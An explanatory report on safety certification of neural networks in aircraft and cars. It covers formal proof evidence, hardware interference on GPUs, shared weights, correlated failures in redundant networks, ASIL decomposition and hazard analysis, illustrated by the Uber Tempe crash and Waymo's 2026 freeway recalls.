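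AI can also help with proofs about ordinary code. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) describes Accord, a system that builds machine-checked arguments that C programs meet their requirements, including memory safety and correct results. Its examples include SHA-256, a standard method for computing a digital fingerprint of a file. SHA-256 has an exact published definition that the code can be compared with. The loops in a neural network's code also have an exact definition, the formula for a weighted sum.

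For the learned function, the main gain may be more trustworthy verification results. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. An outside verifier can supply its bounds as a certificate, and a checker in Lean accepts them only if they agree with its own calculation. A bug in the verifier, or in AI-written code, then leads to a rejected certificate instead of a false guarantee. The competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually.

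It is less certain whether AI could solve the problem of scale. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be enormous. An AI system might find a short proof where today's tools split the problem into millions of cases, but only if a short proof exists. It also cannot settle which property would count as recognising a pedestrian. It could suggest candidates, but people would still have to decide whether a candidate captures what they want.

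### How much testing a proof can replace

Aviation already has rules for using proof as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out how the objectives change when developers use formal methods, and NASA's *DO 333 case studies* presents three worked examples. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods at high integrity levels.

A developer can replace unit tests with proofs. Structural coverage then no longer makes sense, because there are no tests to measure, so DO-333 requires the developer to show instead that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or superfluous parts. An article in Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have met these objectives with a combination of proofs and reviews.

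The hardest demand for a neural network to meet is that its requirements be complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input condition. The collision-avoidance table does this at its grid points, but a few hundred robustness properties for a fire detector leave most input conditions unspecified. The maintenance flag in the cargo-fire program shows why completeness matters, because a proof that the extinguisher discharges in one set of conditions would not show what the program does in the others.

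*Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of slides on the draft, lists two further conditions. The mathematical model must represent the software conservatively, so that whatever developers prove about the model also holds for the software. A model of a network that uses exact real-number arithmetic does not meet this condition unless the proof allows for rounding on the target computer. If developers use any tests to show that the executable code complies with its requirements, they must also measure structural coverage in the usual way.

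According to the same slides, some testing is always necessary, however much developers prove. A proof about source code does not cover the compiler or the processor. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), a discussion paper on aviation software, discusses claiming credit for proofs about the executable code. Such proofs would not rely on the compiler, though they would still rely on the processor.

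For the cargo fire network, a developer could prove that the C code computes the same function as the trained model, within a stated rounding error, and that small changes in brightness do not alter the answer on chosen images. The developer would still need to test the network on images to find out whether it recognises fires. The coverage objective would apply again to those tests, and the three-loop program can meet it with very few inputs.

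## Can independence be shown between software parts, and within a network?

A proof about a neural network's C code covers only that code. In a car or an aircraft, the code usually shares a computer with other programs, and the standards also require evidence that no program can disturb another. Better hardware can largely prevent a network from disturbing other software. It helps much less when functions share the same weights, or when redundant networks make the same mistakes.

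### Three kinds of interference

ISO 26262 distinguishes three ways one piece of software can disturb another. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) gives the usual defence against each. In the table's examples, a network shares a computer with a program that controls the brakes.

| Kind of interference | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | The network occupies the processor, and the brake program runs late | Watchdog |
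| Memory | The network's code overwrites the brake program's data | Memory protection unit |
| Exchange of information | A message to the brake program arrives damaged, late or twice | End-to-end protection |

A watchdog is a timer that a program has to reset at regular intervals. If the brake program runs late, the timer runs out, and the watchdog restarts the program or puts the system into a safe state. The watchdog detects a delay but doesn't prevent one. A memory protection unit, by contrast, is a circuit that prevents interference by blocking any program from reaching memory outside its own area.

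In end-to-end protection, the sender adds data to each message so that the receiver can check it for errors. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks for robots, following IEC 61508. Each message carries a checksum to reveal damage, a running number to reveal repeated or reordered messages, and a time stamp to reveal old ones. The receiver uses a time-out to detect when messages stop altogether.

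These checks establish only that a message arrived as it was sent. If a network outputs a distance of 80 metres for an obstacle that is 8 metres away, the message passes every check. Freedom from interference protects the brake program's memory, time and messages, but it doesn't protect the car if the brake program uses a wrong answer.

Separation also determines how much evidence the network needs. Schildbach explains that all the software on one control unit must meet the highest ASIL of any part of it, unless the developers can show freedom from interference between the parts. Suppose the brake program is at ASIL D and shares a control unit with a network that suggests music, which needs only ordinary quality management. Without separation, the music network would have to meet ASIL D too. This would make an ordinary program more expensive to develop, but for a network the required evidence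 may not exist.

DO-178C has similar rules. A partitioned program may not alter another program's code, data, or inputs and outputs, and it may use the processor only in its scheduled time. The software that enforces the separation must meet the level required of the most critical program it separates. These rules work well on a processor with one core, where only one program runs at a time. On a multicore processor, several programs run at once and can compete for memory even when each runs only in its scheduled time.

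AMC 20-193 is EASA's guidance for multicore processors. The draft that Cima and colleagues quote requires applicants to state whether the processor keeps programs apart in time and in their use of resources, and to document the settings that achieve this. The draft assumes that each program is assigned a core at start-up and stays on it.

### Competition for memory

Partitioning an ordinary processor works well. Yen and colleagues tested a robot arm whose control program runs a thousand times a second alongside camera and navigation software. When all the software shared the processor, 2.04 per cent of the control cycles were more than 50 microseconds off their normal length, and the worst was off by 321.5. After the team gave the control program its own cores, memory and devices, no cycle was off by more than 32.8 microseconds. The robot missed no cycles in either ten-minute recording, so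 the gain was in the precision of the timing.

Mauser, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles*, reviewed 21 studies of car software. They report that partitioning with private memory and fixed cores makes timing more predictable but limits how much work the computer can do in parallel.

Neural networks often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are harder to partition. A GPU contains many clusters of simple arithmetic units, and the clusters share caches and a path to memory. Two programs running on different clusters can still delay each other on that path.

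*Contention-Aware GPU Partitioning and Task-to-Partition Allocation for Real-Time Workloads* (Zahaf, Sañudo Olmedo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much tasks slow each other down on an NVIDIA chip with 68 clusters. A task that mostly moves data took at most 2.300 milliseconds alone, and up to 5.566 milliseconds beside another task of the same kind when each used half of the chip's computing resources. Tasks that mostly calculate slowed down much less when they ran beside tasks that mostly move data. Engineers can therefore reduce the interference by choosing which tasks run together.

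The GPU can also slow programs on the ordinary processor (the CPU) if the two share one memory, as they do in many small computers for robots. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ran a language model on such a machine alongside typical robot tasks, including one that maps nearby obstacles. The robot tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. The same test produced no slowdown on a server whose GPU has its own memory.

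The cause is the amount of data a large network reads. One of the models reads 15.2 gigabytes to produce each token, a word or part of a word. The machine's memory can deliver at most 273 gigabytes a second, so each token would keep the memory busy for about 56 milliseconds even if nothing else used it. The robot tasks have deadlines of 45 to 70 milliseconds. Cutting the GPU from 48 active clusters to 8 barely helped these tasks, because even 8 clusters can send far more memory requests than the CPU. A small perception network would read much less data.

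Zhang and Ma's remedy relies on the regularity of a network's arithmetic, which lets engineers know how much data each layer reads even though they cannot predict exactly when a pass through the network will finish. The scheduler estimates how much GPU traffic each robot task can tolerate and still meet its deadline, then releases a few layers at a time within that limit. It was the only method tested that consistently kept missed deadlines below 2 per cent. Pausing the model whenever a robot task was running led to 84.8 per cent of deadlines being missed in one test, because the pause took effect only after the current pass had finished.

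A limit of 2 per cent is still a weak guarantee, because a task that runs ten times a second could miss a deadline every five seconds on average. The robot may cope if the next obstacle map arrives a tenth of a second later, but the developers would have to show that it does.

Other software can also interfere with a network. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) ran an image classifier on the CPU of a small NVIDIA computer while other programs loaded the machine. The average time per image rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, above the limit of 100, and the slowest 1 per cent of images took 165 milliseconds or more. The classifier's answers did not change, so an accuracy test would have missed the problem. On the computer's GPU, the same classifier stayed below 11 milliseconds under the same load, but the two versions used different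 software and numerical precision, which put the CPU at some disadvantage.

### Partitions inside a graphics processor

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VUDA*, divided a GPU between a driving-perception network and a program that draws 60 images a second. The network exceeded its time budget in 80.1 per cent of its runs without the partition, and in none when each program had its own GPU clusters.

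But the right division can be hard to find. In a virtual-reality test under heavy load, the team allowed the drawing program to miss 1 per cent of its deadlines and a perception program to miss 5 per cent. The team chose the 5 per cent limit after looking at the data. Both programs stayed within their limits when perception had 20 of the chip's groups of clusters. With 16 groups, perception missed every deadline, and with 22, both programs exceeded their limits. The method also relies on an undocumented control in NVIDIA's chips, and the programs still share cache and memory bandwidth.

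NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) also divides the memory, but it is a feature of the company's larger chips. In tests from January 2026, two copies of an image classifier ran side by side on an A100, a data-centre chip. One ran at the highest rate it could sustain alone while the other's rate gradually rose. With MIG, a medium-sized classifier had almost no time-outs, but a large one still had some at high rates.

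The same tests showed that programs can also interfere through the power supply. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small chip for robots, each classifier had its own half of the clusters. Together they used nearly 20 watts, the chip's limit, so the clock speed suddenly fell to about half and both ran late despite the partition. On a larger chip with power to spare, the same partition separated them almost completely. A developer who checks only memory and processor time could miss this interference.

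Measurements like these may not be enough for an aircraft, because GPU makers keep much of their design secret. Daedalean described the difficulties in an appendix to its work with EASA. According to Cima and colleagues, EASA at first withheld the appendix for confidentiality, then published it in January 2024. In it, Daedalean explains why it prefers FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure themselves, so the company is defending a choice it had already made.

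It describes several problems for an assessor. One AMD chip runs about 650 kilobytes of secret internal code, which controls the chip's power and schedules its work. Manufacturers also sell partly faulty chips with the bad regions switched off, so two chips sold as the same product can route data differently, and timing measured on one may not hold for the other. Daedalean signed confidentiality agreements but still could not get enough information for more than a basic safety analysis.

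GPUs also break the assumption in AMC 20-193 that software stays on a fixed core, because the hardware assigns work to clusters at run time. Cima and colleagues suggest that engineers could address this by measuring a limited set of configurations in advance and allowing only those. This might work because a network uses only a few small programs, and each cluster runs the same program in near lock-step on different data. The appendix calls the approach hard, though "not infeasible".

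None of these obstacles comes from learning. A GPU that draws a map would cause the same problems, and a frozen network is in some ways easier for other software to share hardware with, because its demand for data is so regular. Developers can already separate the network from other software by giving it its own chip and memory. This adds cost, weight and power consumption, but developers then only have to protect the messages between the chips.

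### Functions that share weights

Partitioning can separate a network from other software, but one network often performs several functions. A car might use the same network to detect pedestrians for the brakes and to read speed signs for a display. If the developers cannot separate the two functions, the whole network, including the part that reads signs, must meet the safety level required for braking. A memory protection unit cannot separate them, because both functions need to read the same weights.

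A tiny example shows what sharing does. Suppose a neuron responds to upright outlines, and its output is

*h* = ReLU(*w* × *u*)

where *u* is the strength of the outline and *w* is 1. The network reports a pedestrian if *h* is above 1. A second neuron responds to wheels with an output *r*, and the network reports a cyclist if *h* + *r* is above 2.

The network mistakes a signpost for a pedestrian, so the engineers retrain it with more pictures of signposts. Training lowers *w* to 0.8.

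| Image | *u* | *r* | Before, with *w* = 1 | After, with *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.5 | 0 | *h* = 1.5, reports pedestrian | *h* = 1.2, reports pedestrian |
| Signpost | 1.2 | 0 | *h* = 1.2, reports pedestrian | *h* = 0.96, reports nothing |
| Cyclist at dusk | 0.9 | 1.15 | *h* + *r* = 2.05, reports cyclist | *h* + *r* = 1.87, reports nothing |

The retraining worked for signposts, but the network now misses a cyclist it used to detect, even though nobody changed the rule for cyclists or added a picture of one.

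This happens because training adjusts a shared weight to reduce the total error:

change in *w* = −η × (slope of the pedestrian error + slope of the cyclist error)

Here η is a small step size, and each slope is the rate at which that error changes as *w* increases. If the new pictures contain no cyclists, the second slope is missing, so the weight can move to a value that works badly for cyclists. Engineers can mix the old pictures back in, which usually helps. But training reduces the total error, so the error on cyclists can still rise slightly if the error on pedestrians falls by more. In the extreme case, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, a network trained on a new task loses most of its ability at an old one.

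An overall score may not reveal such a change, just as it did not reveal the false rule in Usman and colleagues' white-square experiment. Developers who retrain a network therefore have to repeat the tests for every function and every condition. With ordinary software, they could use the traceability records to identify which tests a change affects.

Freezing part of the network gives the engineers more control. In the example, they could leave *w* at 1 and raise the threshold for pedestrians to 1.3. The network would then not report the signpost, which scores 1.2, but would still report the pedestrian, who scores 1.5. The cyclist's score would stay at 2.05, because the network would calculate it from the same numbers in the same way as before. By comparing the two weight files, an engineer can confirm without testing that the cyclist's score is unchanged for every possible image.

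That is strong evidence, of a kind that suits the existing standards, but it holds only if the functions stay separate all the way to the output. Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. If the pedestrian and the cyclist both score 1, each gets 50 per cent. If a change raises the pedestrian's score to 2, the cyclist's probability falls to 27 per cent, although its own score hasn't changed.

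Freezing also limits what the network can learn. With the threshold at 1.3, the network would miss a faint pedestrian at 1.2 whom it previously detected, and it cannot learn a better way to tell people from signposts. Freezing does not remove shared weaknesses either. If the upright-outline neuron fails in the dark, the network may miss pedestrians and cyclists at the same time. Frozen layers can therefore show that a change to one function did not affect another, but not that the two fail independently.

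A more thorough modular design uses a separate network for each function. The sign reader could then stay at a low integrity level while the pedestrian detector met a higher one, provided the developers isolated the two from each other on the hardware. Two networks need more computing power than one and read more data, which increases competition for memory.

### Redundant networks that fail together

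Engineers also use separate networks for the same function, so that one can catch the other's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often they fail on the same images. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) measures this by the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0 means that there is no link between the failures of the two networks, and 1 means that they always fail together. If each network fails with probability *p* and the correlation is ρ, then

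P(both fail) = *p*² + ρ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

For two networks that each fail on 1 per cent of images, this gives:

| Correlation | Both fail | Compared with independence | First network's failures that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 time | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times | 69% |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3, modest in many fields, removes most of the benefit of a second network here. Even a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate. More reliable networks don't solve the problem, because for small *p* the joint failure rate is close to ρ × *p*. If the correlation stays at 0.3, halving each network's failure rate only halves the joint rate, whereas with independent networks it would cut the joint rate to a quarter.

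Two networks can be correlated even if they share no weights, training images or engineers. Suppose one image in 50 shows fog, and each network fails on 40 per cent of those images. On clear images, each fails about 0.2 per cent of the time, which brings its overall rate to 1 per cent. Suppose also that their failures are completely independent within each kind of weather. Then

P(both fail) = 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.002² ≈ 0.0032

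This is 0.32 per cent, and the correlation is about 0.31. The correlation arises entirely because both networks fail more often in fog. If the developers tested only in clear weather, they would find no correlation and conclude that both networks fail together about four times in a million. That conclusion would be right if the system never operated in fog, so a narrower operational design domain can make redundancy much more effective. To exclude fog, the developers would need to know that it was the problem and be able to detect it reliably.

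According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), freedom from interference can often deal with the common causes of software and hardware faults. But when components work as built and still perform too poorly, engineers can only reduce the effect of common causes, for example by using different kinds of sensor. Fog affects a camera much more than a radar, so pairing a camera with a radar should help more than pairing two cameras.

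Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams wrote versions of the same ordinary program, and concludes that such versions are likely to contain the same errors. Separately trained networks often have even more in common, such as public image collections, standard designs and labelling rules. This is a reason to expect their errors to be correlated, but how strongly has to be measured on the networks concerned. The runway sign classifier's developers did not measure this.

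Such measurements take a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule for trials without a failure, the developers need 30,000 images with no joint failure to show directly that both networks fail together less than 0.01 per cent of the time. Showing that one network fails less than 1 per cent of the time takes 300 images without a failure. A small test could easily mislead the developers, because two networks whose failures have a correlation of 0.3 have about a 40 per cent chance of never failing together in 300 images.

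If developers have to measure joint failures to justify multiplying the two networks' failure rates, they need about as many images as they would to test the pair as a single system. Redundancy was supposed to avoid that much testing by letting them test each network separately.

### What this means for ASIL decomposition

ISO 26262 allows developers to meet a strict requirement with two less strict ones, a step called ASIL decomposition. For example, two redundant components at ASIL B can together meet a requirement at ASIL D. According to Schildbach, each component must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

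Decomposition looks ideal for neural networks, because evidence for ASIL B is easier to produce than evidence for ASIL D. The standard's figures for earlier use suggest how much the second component has to contribute. Schildbach reports that developers who want credit for a component's record in earlier use must show an incident rate below 1 in 10⁹ hours for ASIL D and 100 in 10⁹ hours for ASIL B. These rates are not the test for decomposition, but they differ by a factor of 100. Adding a second network that fails 1 per cent of the time improves safety by a factor of 100 if the two networks' failures are independent, but by a factor of only about 3 if the correlation between them is 0.3.

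Two cameras, each with its own network, are a poor basis for decomposition unless the developers have measured how often both fail together in the conditions of use. Where radar alone can do the task, pairing a network with a conventional radar program is more likely to justify decomposition, because the two depend on different physical signals and only the network was trained on examples.

### A transformer with built-in redundancy

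*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the redundancy inside one large network. In the proposal, each sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that converts measurements into a list of numbers. All the encoders use the same format, so a transformer can combine their outputs. A transformer is a network design in which each part of the input can influence how the network processes every other part, through a mechanism called attention. Separate decoders then produce results such as object positions or driving commands.

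If the camera fails, the network can still get information from the laser scanner (LiDAR). Kirchner and colleagues compare the separate encoders to the independent components of ASIL decomposition, and the attention mechanism to the voting circuits in conventional redundant systems.

The first comparison fails where the signals merge, because every encoder's output passes through the same transformer. An error in the transformer's weights can affect the result whatever the sensors measure. The outlined implementation merges the signals even earlier. It projects the LiDAR measurements onto the camera image, aligns the two, and feeds the combined data to a single vision network. An alignment error could therefore corrupt the data from both sensors at once.

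Attention also differs from a vote. An engineer can write a voting rule, such as "brake if either sensor reports an obstacle", and test every combination of reports. Attention gives each source a weight that depends on training. Suppose the LiDAR branch's confidence that there is an obstacle is 90 per cent, the camera branch's is zero, and the trained network gives the camera four-fifths of the weight. In a simple weighted average, the combined confidence is 18 per cent, and the car doesn't brake, although the voting rule would have stopped it.

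The proposal is a concept without experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work. It may still help keep a car running when a sensor fails, since the sensors measure different things. Engineers could test that by disabling or corrupting one sensor at a time and measuring how often the network still finds the obstacles. To claim decomposition as well, they would need at least two complete paths from sensor to decision that share no learned part, and they would need to measure how often both paths fail together.

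## Can the hazards of a learned function be listed in advance?

Engineers can list most of the harms a neural network's output could cause, but they have much more trouble listing the conditions in which the network will produce a harmful output. They need to know which conditions matter before they choose their tests, and in conventional practice they learn this from hazard analysis. If they test two networks only in clear weather, for example, the networks will look independent even if both fail in fog.

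### How engineers look for hazards

The common methods differ mainly in where the search begins.

| Method | Starting point | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Functional hazard assessment (aircraft) | What the system is for | What happens if the extinguisher never discharges, or discharges without a fire? |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment (cars) | A malfunction combined with a driving situation | What happens if the brakes engage by themselves on a motorway? |
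| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | A single part | What happens if the smoke sensor always reports "no smoke"? |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | A command from one part of the system to another | When would a discharge command be dangerous? |

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA to find accidents in which no part breaks. Engineers draw the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, then examine each command. A command can be missing when needed, harmful when given, badly timed, or too long or too short. For the cargo-fire system, they might realise that a discharge could suffocate someone loading the hold, even if the sensor and the program work perfectly. Van Eikema Hommes feared that ISO 26262 leaves out such accidents.

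None of the standards requires a provably complete list of hazards. ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify hazards systematically, and IEC 61508 calls for the hazards in all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse. DO-178C leaves hazard analysis to the system engineers. Their guidance, ARP4761, describes functional hazard assessment as systematic and comprehensive, but the assessment has to cover all the aircraft's functions, which people have already written down, and not everything the aircraft might encounter.

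### Four words for a pedestrian detector

Chemical engineers search for hazards by applying short prompts, called guide words, to each flow in a plant. The same technique works on the output of a car's pedestrian detector.

| Guide word | What the detector does | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Reports nothing when a pedestrian is there | Drive into the pedestrian |
| Wrong | Reports the wrong place, direction or kind of object | Brake too little, or steer towards the pedestrian |
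| Late | Reports the pedestrian after the car can no longer stop | Hit the pedestrian at a lower speed |
| Extra | Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | Brake hard and be hit from behind |

Engineers can quantify some of these rows. A car travelling at *v* metres per second that slows by *a* metres per second each second needs *v*² ÷ 2*a* metres to stop. At 20 metres per second (45 mph) with *a* = 7, that is about 29 metres, so a correct report at 25 metres comes too late for the car to stop within that distance.

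More guide words would lengthen the table a little, but it would stay short because the detector has one kind of output and the car can only brake, steer or carry on. The table would be the same for a hand-written detector, which fits Salay and colleagues' finding that machine learning brings no new kinds of failure.

The causes are harder to list. The detector might report nothing because of low sun, a wheelchair, a large umbrella, or a person carrying a mirror. Engineers can keep adding to this list but can never know that it is complete. The list for the hand-written cargo-fire program can be completed, because its three true-or-false inputs have only eight combinations. A network that receives 16,384 pixels has far too many possible inputs to list.

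### Why the search cannot start from single neurons

FMEA works when each part has a specific function. In the small network that reports the difference between two temperature sensors, the first neuron measures how much warmer the first sensor is than the second. If that neuron is stuck at zero, the network misses every case where the first sensor is warmer, and an engineer can record this as the effect of the failure.

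Engineers do not assign specific functions to individual neurons in a trained network. For a network with 3,000 neurons and only two failure modes each, stuck at zero and stuck at a high value, the analysis would have 6,000 rows. In nearly every row, the engineer could write only that the network's output may change for some images. Fault injection would show which test images are affected, but the results would apply only to those images and that set of weights.

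A more basic problem is that when a network misses a pedestrian, each neuron has normally multiplied and added its numbers correctly, so a search for broken parts finds none. FMEA is still useful for the hardware. In the common 32-bit number format, a memory fault that flips one bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and engineers can protect the memory against such faults. FMEA is also useful for the network as a whole, where the failure modes are the rows of the guide-word table.

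### ISO 21448 and the unknown

ISO 21448 applies to cars whose equipment works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) explains the standard's chain of causes. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in part of the system. When a circumstance called a triggering condition exposes this weakness, that part gives an inadequate output, which may lead to hazardous behaviour by the car.

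One example is a network that was never trained on a certain kind of road sign requiring drivers to stop. This gap in its training creates a weakness, and encountering the sign triggers it. The network fails to recognise the sign, and the car may not stop. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the output is wrong but causes no harm.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, argue that engineers must consider what causes a wrong output, because very different conditions can cause the same one. A network might miss a stop sign because someone has put a misleading sticker on it, or because the training images included no signs of that design. More training images of that design would fix the second problem but might do nothing about the sticker, so engineers still need the long list of conditions as well as the short list of harmful outcomes.

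ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Known to the engineers | Unknown to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | They have checked that the car copes | The car would cope, though nobody has checked |
| Unsafe | They know that the car does not cope | The car would not cope, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers can make a known unsafe scenario safe or keep the car out of it. They look for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and test driving, but the standard does not require them to find every one. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor the cars in service to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks.

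Listing a condition also affects training. Training normally counts every image equally, so if ten of 10,000 images show a person in a wheelchair, a network that misses all ten loses only 0.1 per cent of its score. Engineers can give those images more weight because the harm would be severe, but only if somebody has thought to list wheelchair users.

### What 1,296 combinations leave out

The runway sign classifier shows how a careful list grows. Dmitriev and colleagues named three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day for their images, along with three bands each for distance, camera height and sideways offset:

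3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations

The 500 simulator images for the first network could cover at most 500 of these combinations. But the written requirements are met if each value appears at least once, which four well-chosen images could achieve. Testers often compromise by covering every pair of values, such as fog at dusk or snow at 10 to 12 metres. That takes at least 16 images here and no more than 25. Covering only pairs is reasonable if most failures depend on one or two conditions, but the developers would have to support that assumption about their network.

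None of the 1,296 combinations includes a truck hiding part of the sign. Night is missing too, but the team had decided that the classifier needs to meet its target only in normal light, and an assessor can examine that decision. The data requirements contain no record of whether anyone considered the truck.

Adding the condition "partly hidden, yes or no" would double the number of combinations to 2,592. Ten such additions would raise the original 1,296 to 1,327,104. Even then, testing by pairs would keep the number of images manageable. Conditions that nobody named, such as the foil wrapping in the cargo hold, are a larger problem than the size of the list.

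### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. It was driving itself, with an operator on board to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The driving system then kept changing its mind about what she was, in the sense that its classification of her changed repeatedly:

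| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
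| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

According to the NTSB, "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian and tracked their movement, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road.

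By the time the system detected an emergency, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. It suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act. After that second, it was designed to slow the car gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

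In terms of the guide words, the detector was first wrong and then late. A short analysis would have listed both outcomes. The missing item was the condition, a person crossing between junctions, which the design did not take into account even though people in the company knew about the hazard. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed this way, and their training covered such people. The NTSB concluded that such crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city.

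The Tempe crash is therefore weak evidence that hazards cannot be listed, and better evidence that Uber failed to list a foreseeable one. The NTSB also criticised the company's safety culture and its oversight of operators. Some of the faults were ordinary design decisions. A reviewer could have read the rule that discarded earlier positions and asked what would happen if the classification kept changing. STPA might have prompted that question, since analysts using it consider why a controller would fail to give a brake command when the car needs to brake.

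Once the condition had been identified, Uber was able to change the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, the updated system classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is encouraging, but simulating a crash that engineers have already studied cannot show how the software would handle a condition nobody has identified.

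A second layer of protection might have worked without any such list. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

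The driverless-taxi company Waymo had a different problem in 2026, because its engineers knew about the dangerous condition and had already tried to fix it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the first incidents. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

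Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving and updated the software of 3,871 cars. The update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones, rank them above other hazards and slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and the help its remote staff could give. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

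The problem recurred in the autumn. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, but the three entries in the recall documents suggest it happened on the 9th.

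California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones with workers and equipment present. The department stressed that they did this even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. It also cited a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers slow the traffic behind them.

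Waymo emphasised that the entry on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The company also restricted freeway driving in other states to "evaluate our performance", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Potter quotes Waymo as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company is right that nobody was hurt, but that description is hard to reconcile with 11 entries in 40 days after a recall for the same problem.

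Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo announced on 20 November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and the second concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that new software had already fixed the second problem. At the end of November, Waymo still had no software fix for the first, so it kept its driverless cars off freeways.

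In the terms of ISO 21448, freeway construction had been a known unsafe scenario since April, and the June update was supposed to make it safe. But "freeway construction" is a single entry that covers countless arrangements of cones, signs, trucks and lights, and a car may handle one arrangement and fail at another. With a learned function, engineers can test some of these arrangements, but they can't read the rule that the network applies to the rest. The recall report doesn't separate learned from conventional software, however, and the wrong priority between hazards may have been a fault in either.

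### Can a smaller domain and field monitoring close the list?

Abrecht and colleagues argue against any complete list of hazards for an open road, because they consider it practically impossible to determine every property of the world that matters to a network. An engineer can describe a junction by its lanes, signs and traffic, then add the lighting, colours and textures, but the possible variations at the level of pixels are practically endless. The world also changes after training ends, as new kinds of vehicles and signs appear. They conclude that there will always be a gap between the data and the domain, and add that unknown influences affect every automated driving system, with or without a neural network.

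This argument applies to open environments. Engineers can list every hazard of the simplified collision-avoidance systems with Safety Nets because they can check every grid point. Between these extremes, developers can shorten the list by shrinking the operational design domain. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, it removes "freeway construction" from the list, including arrangements nobody has imagined. The company did something similar after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

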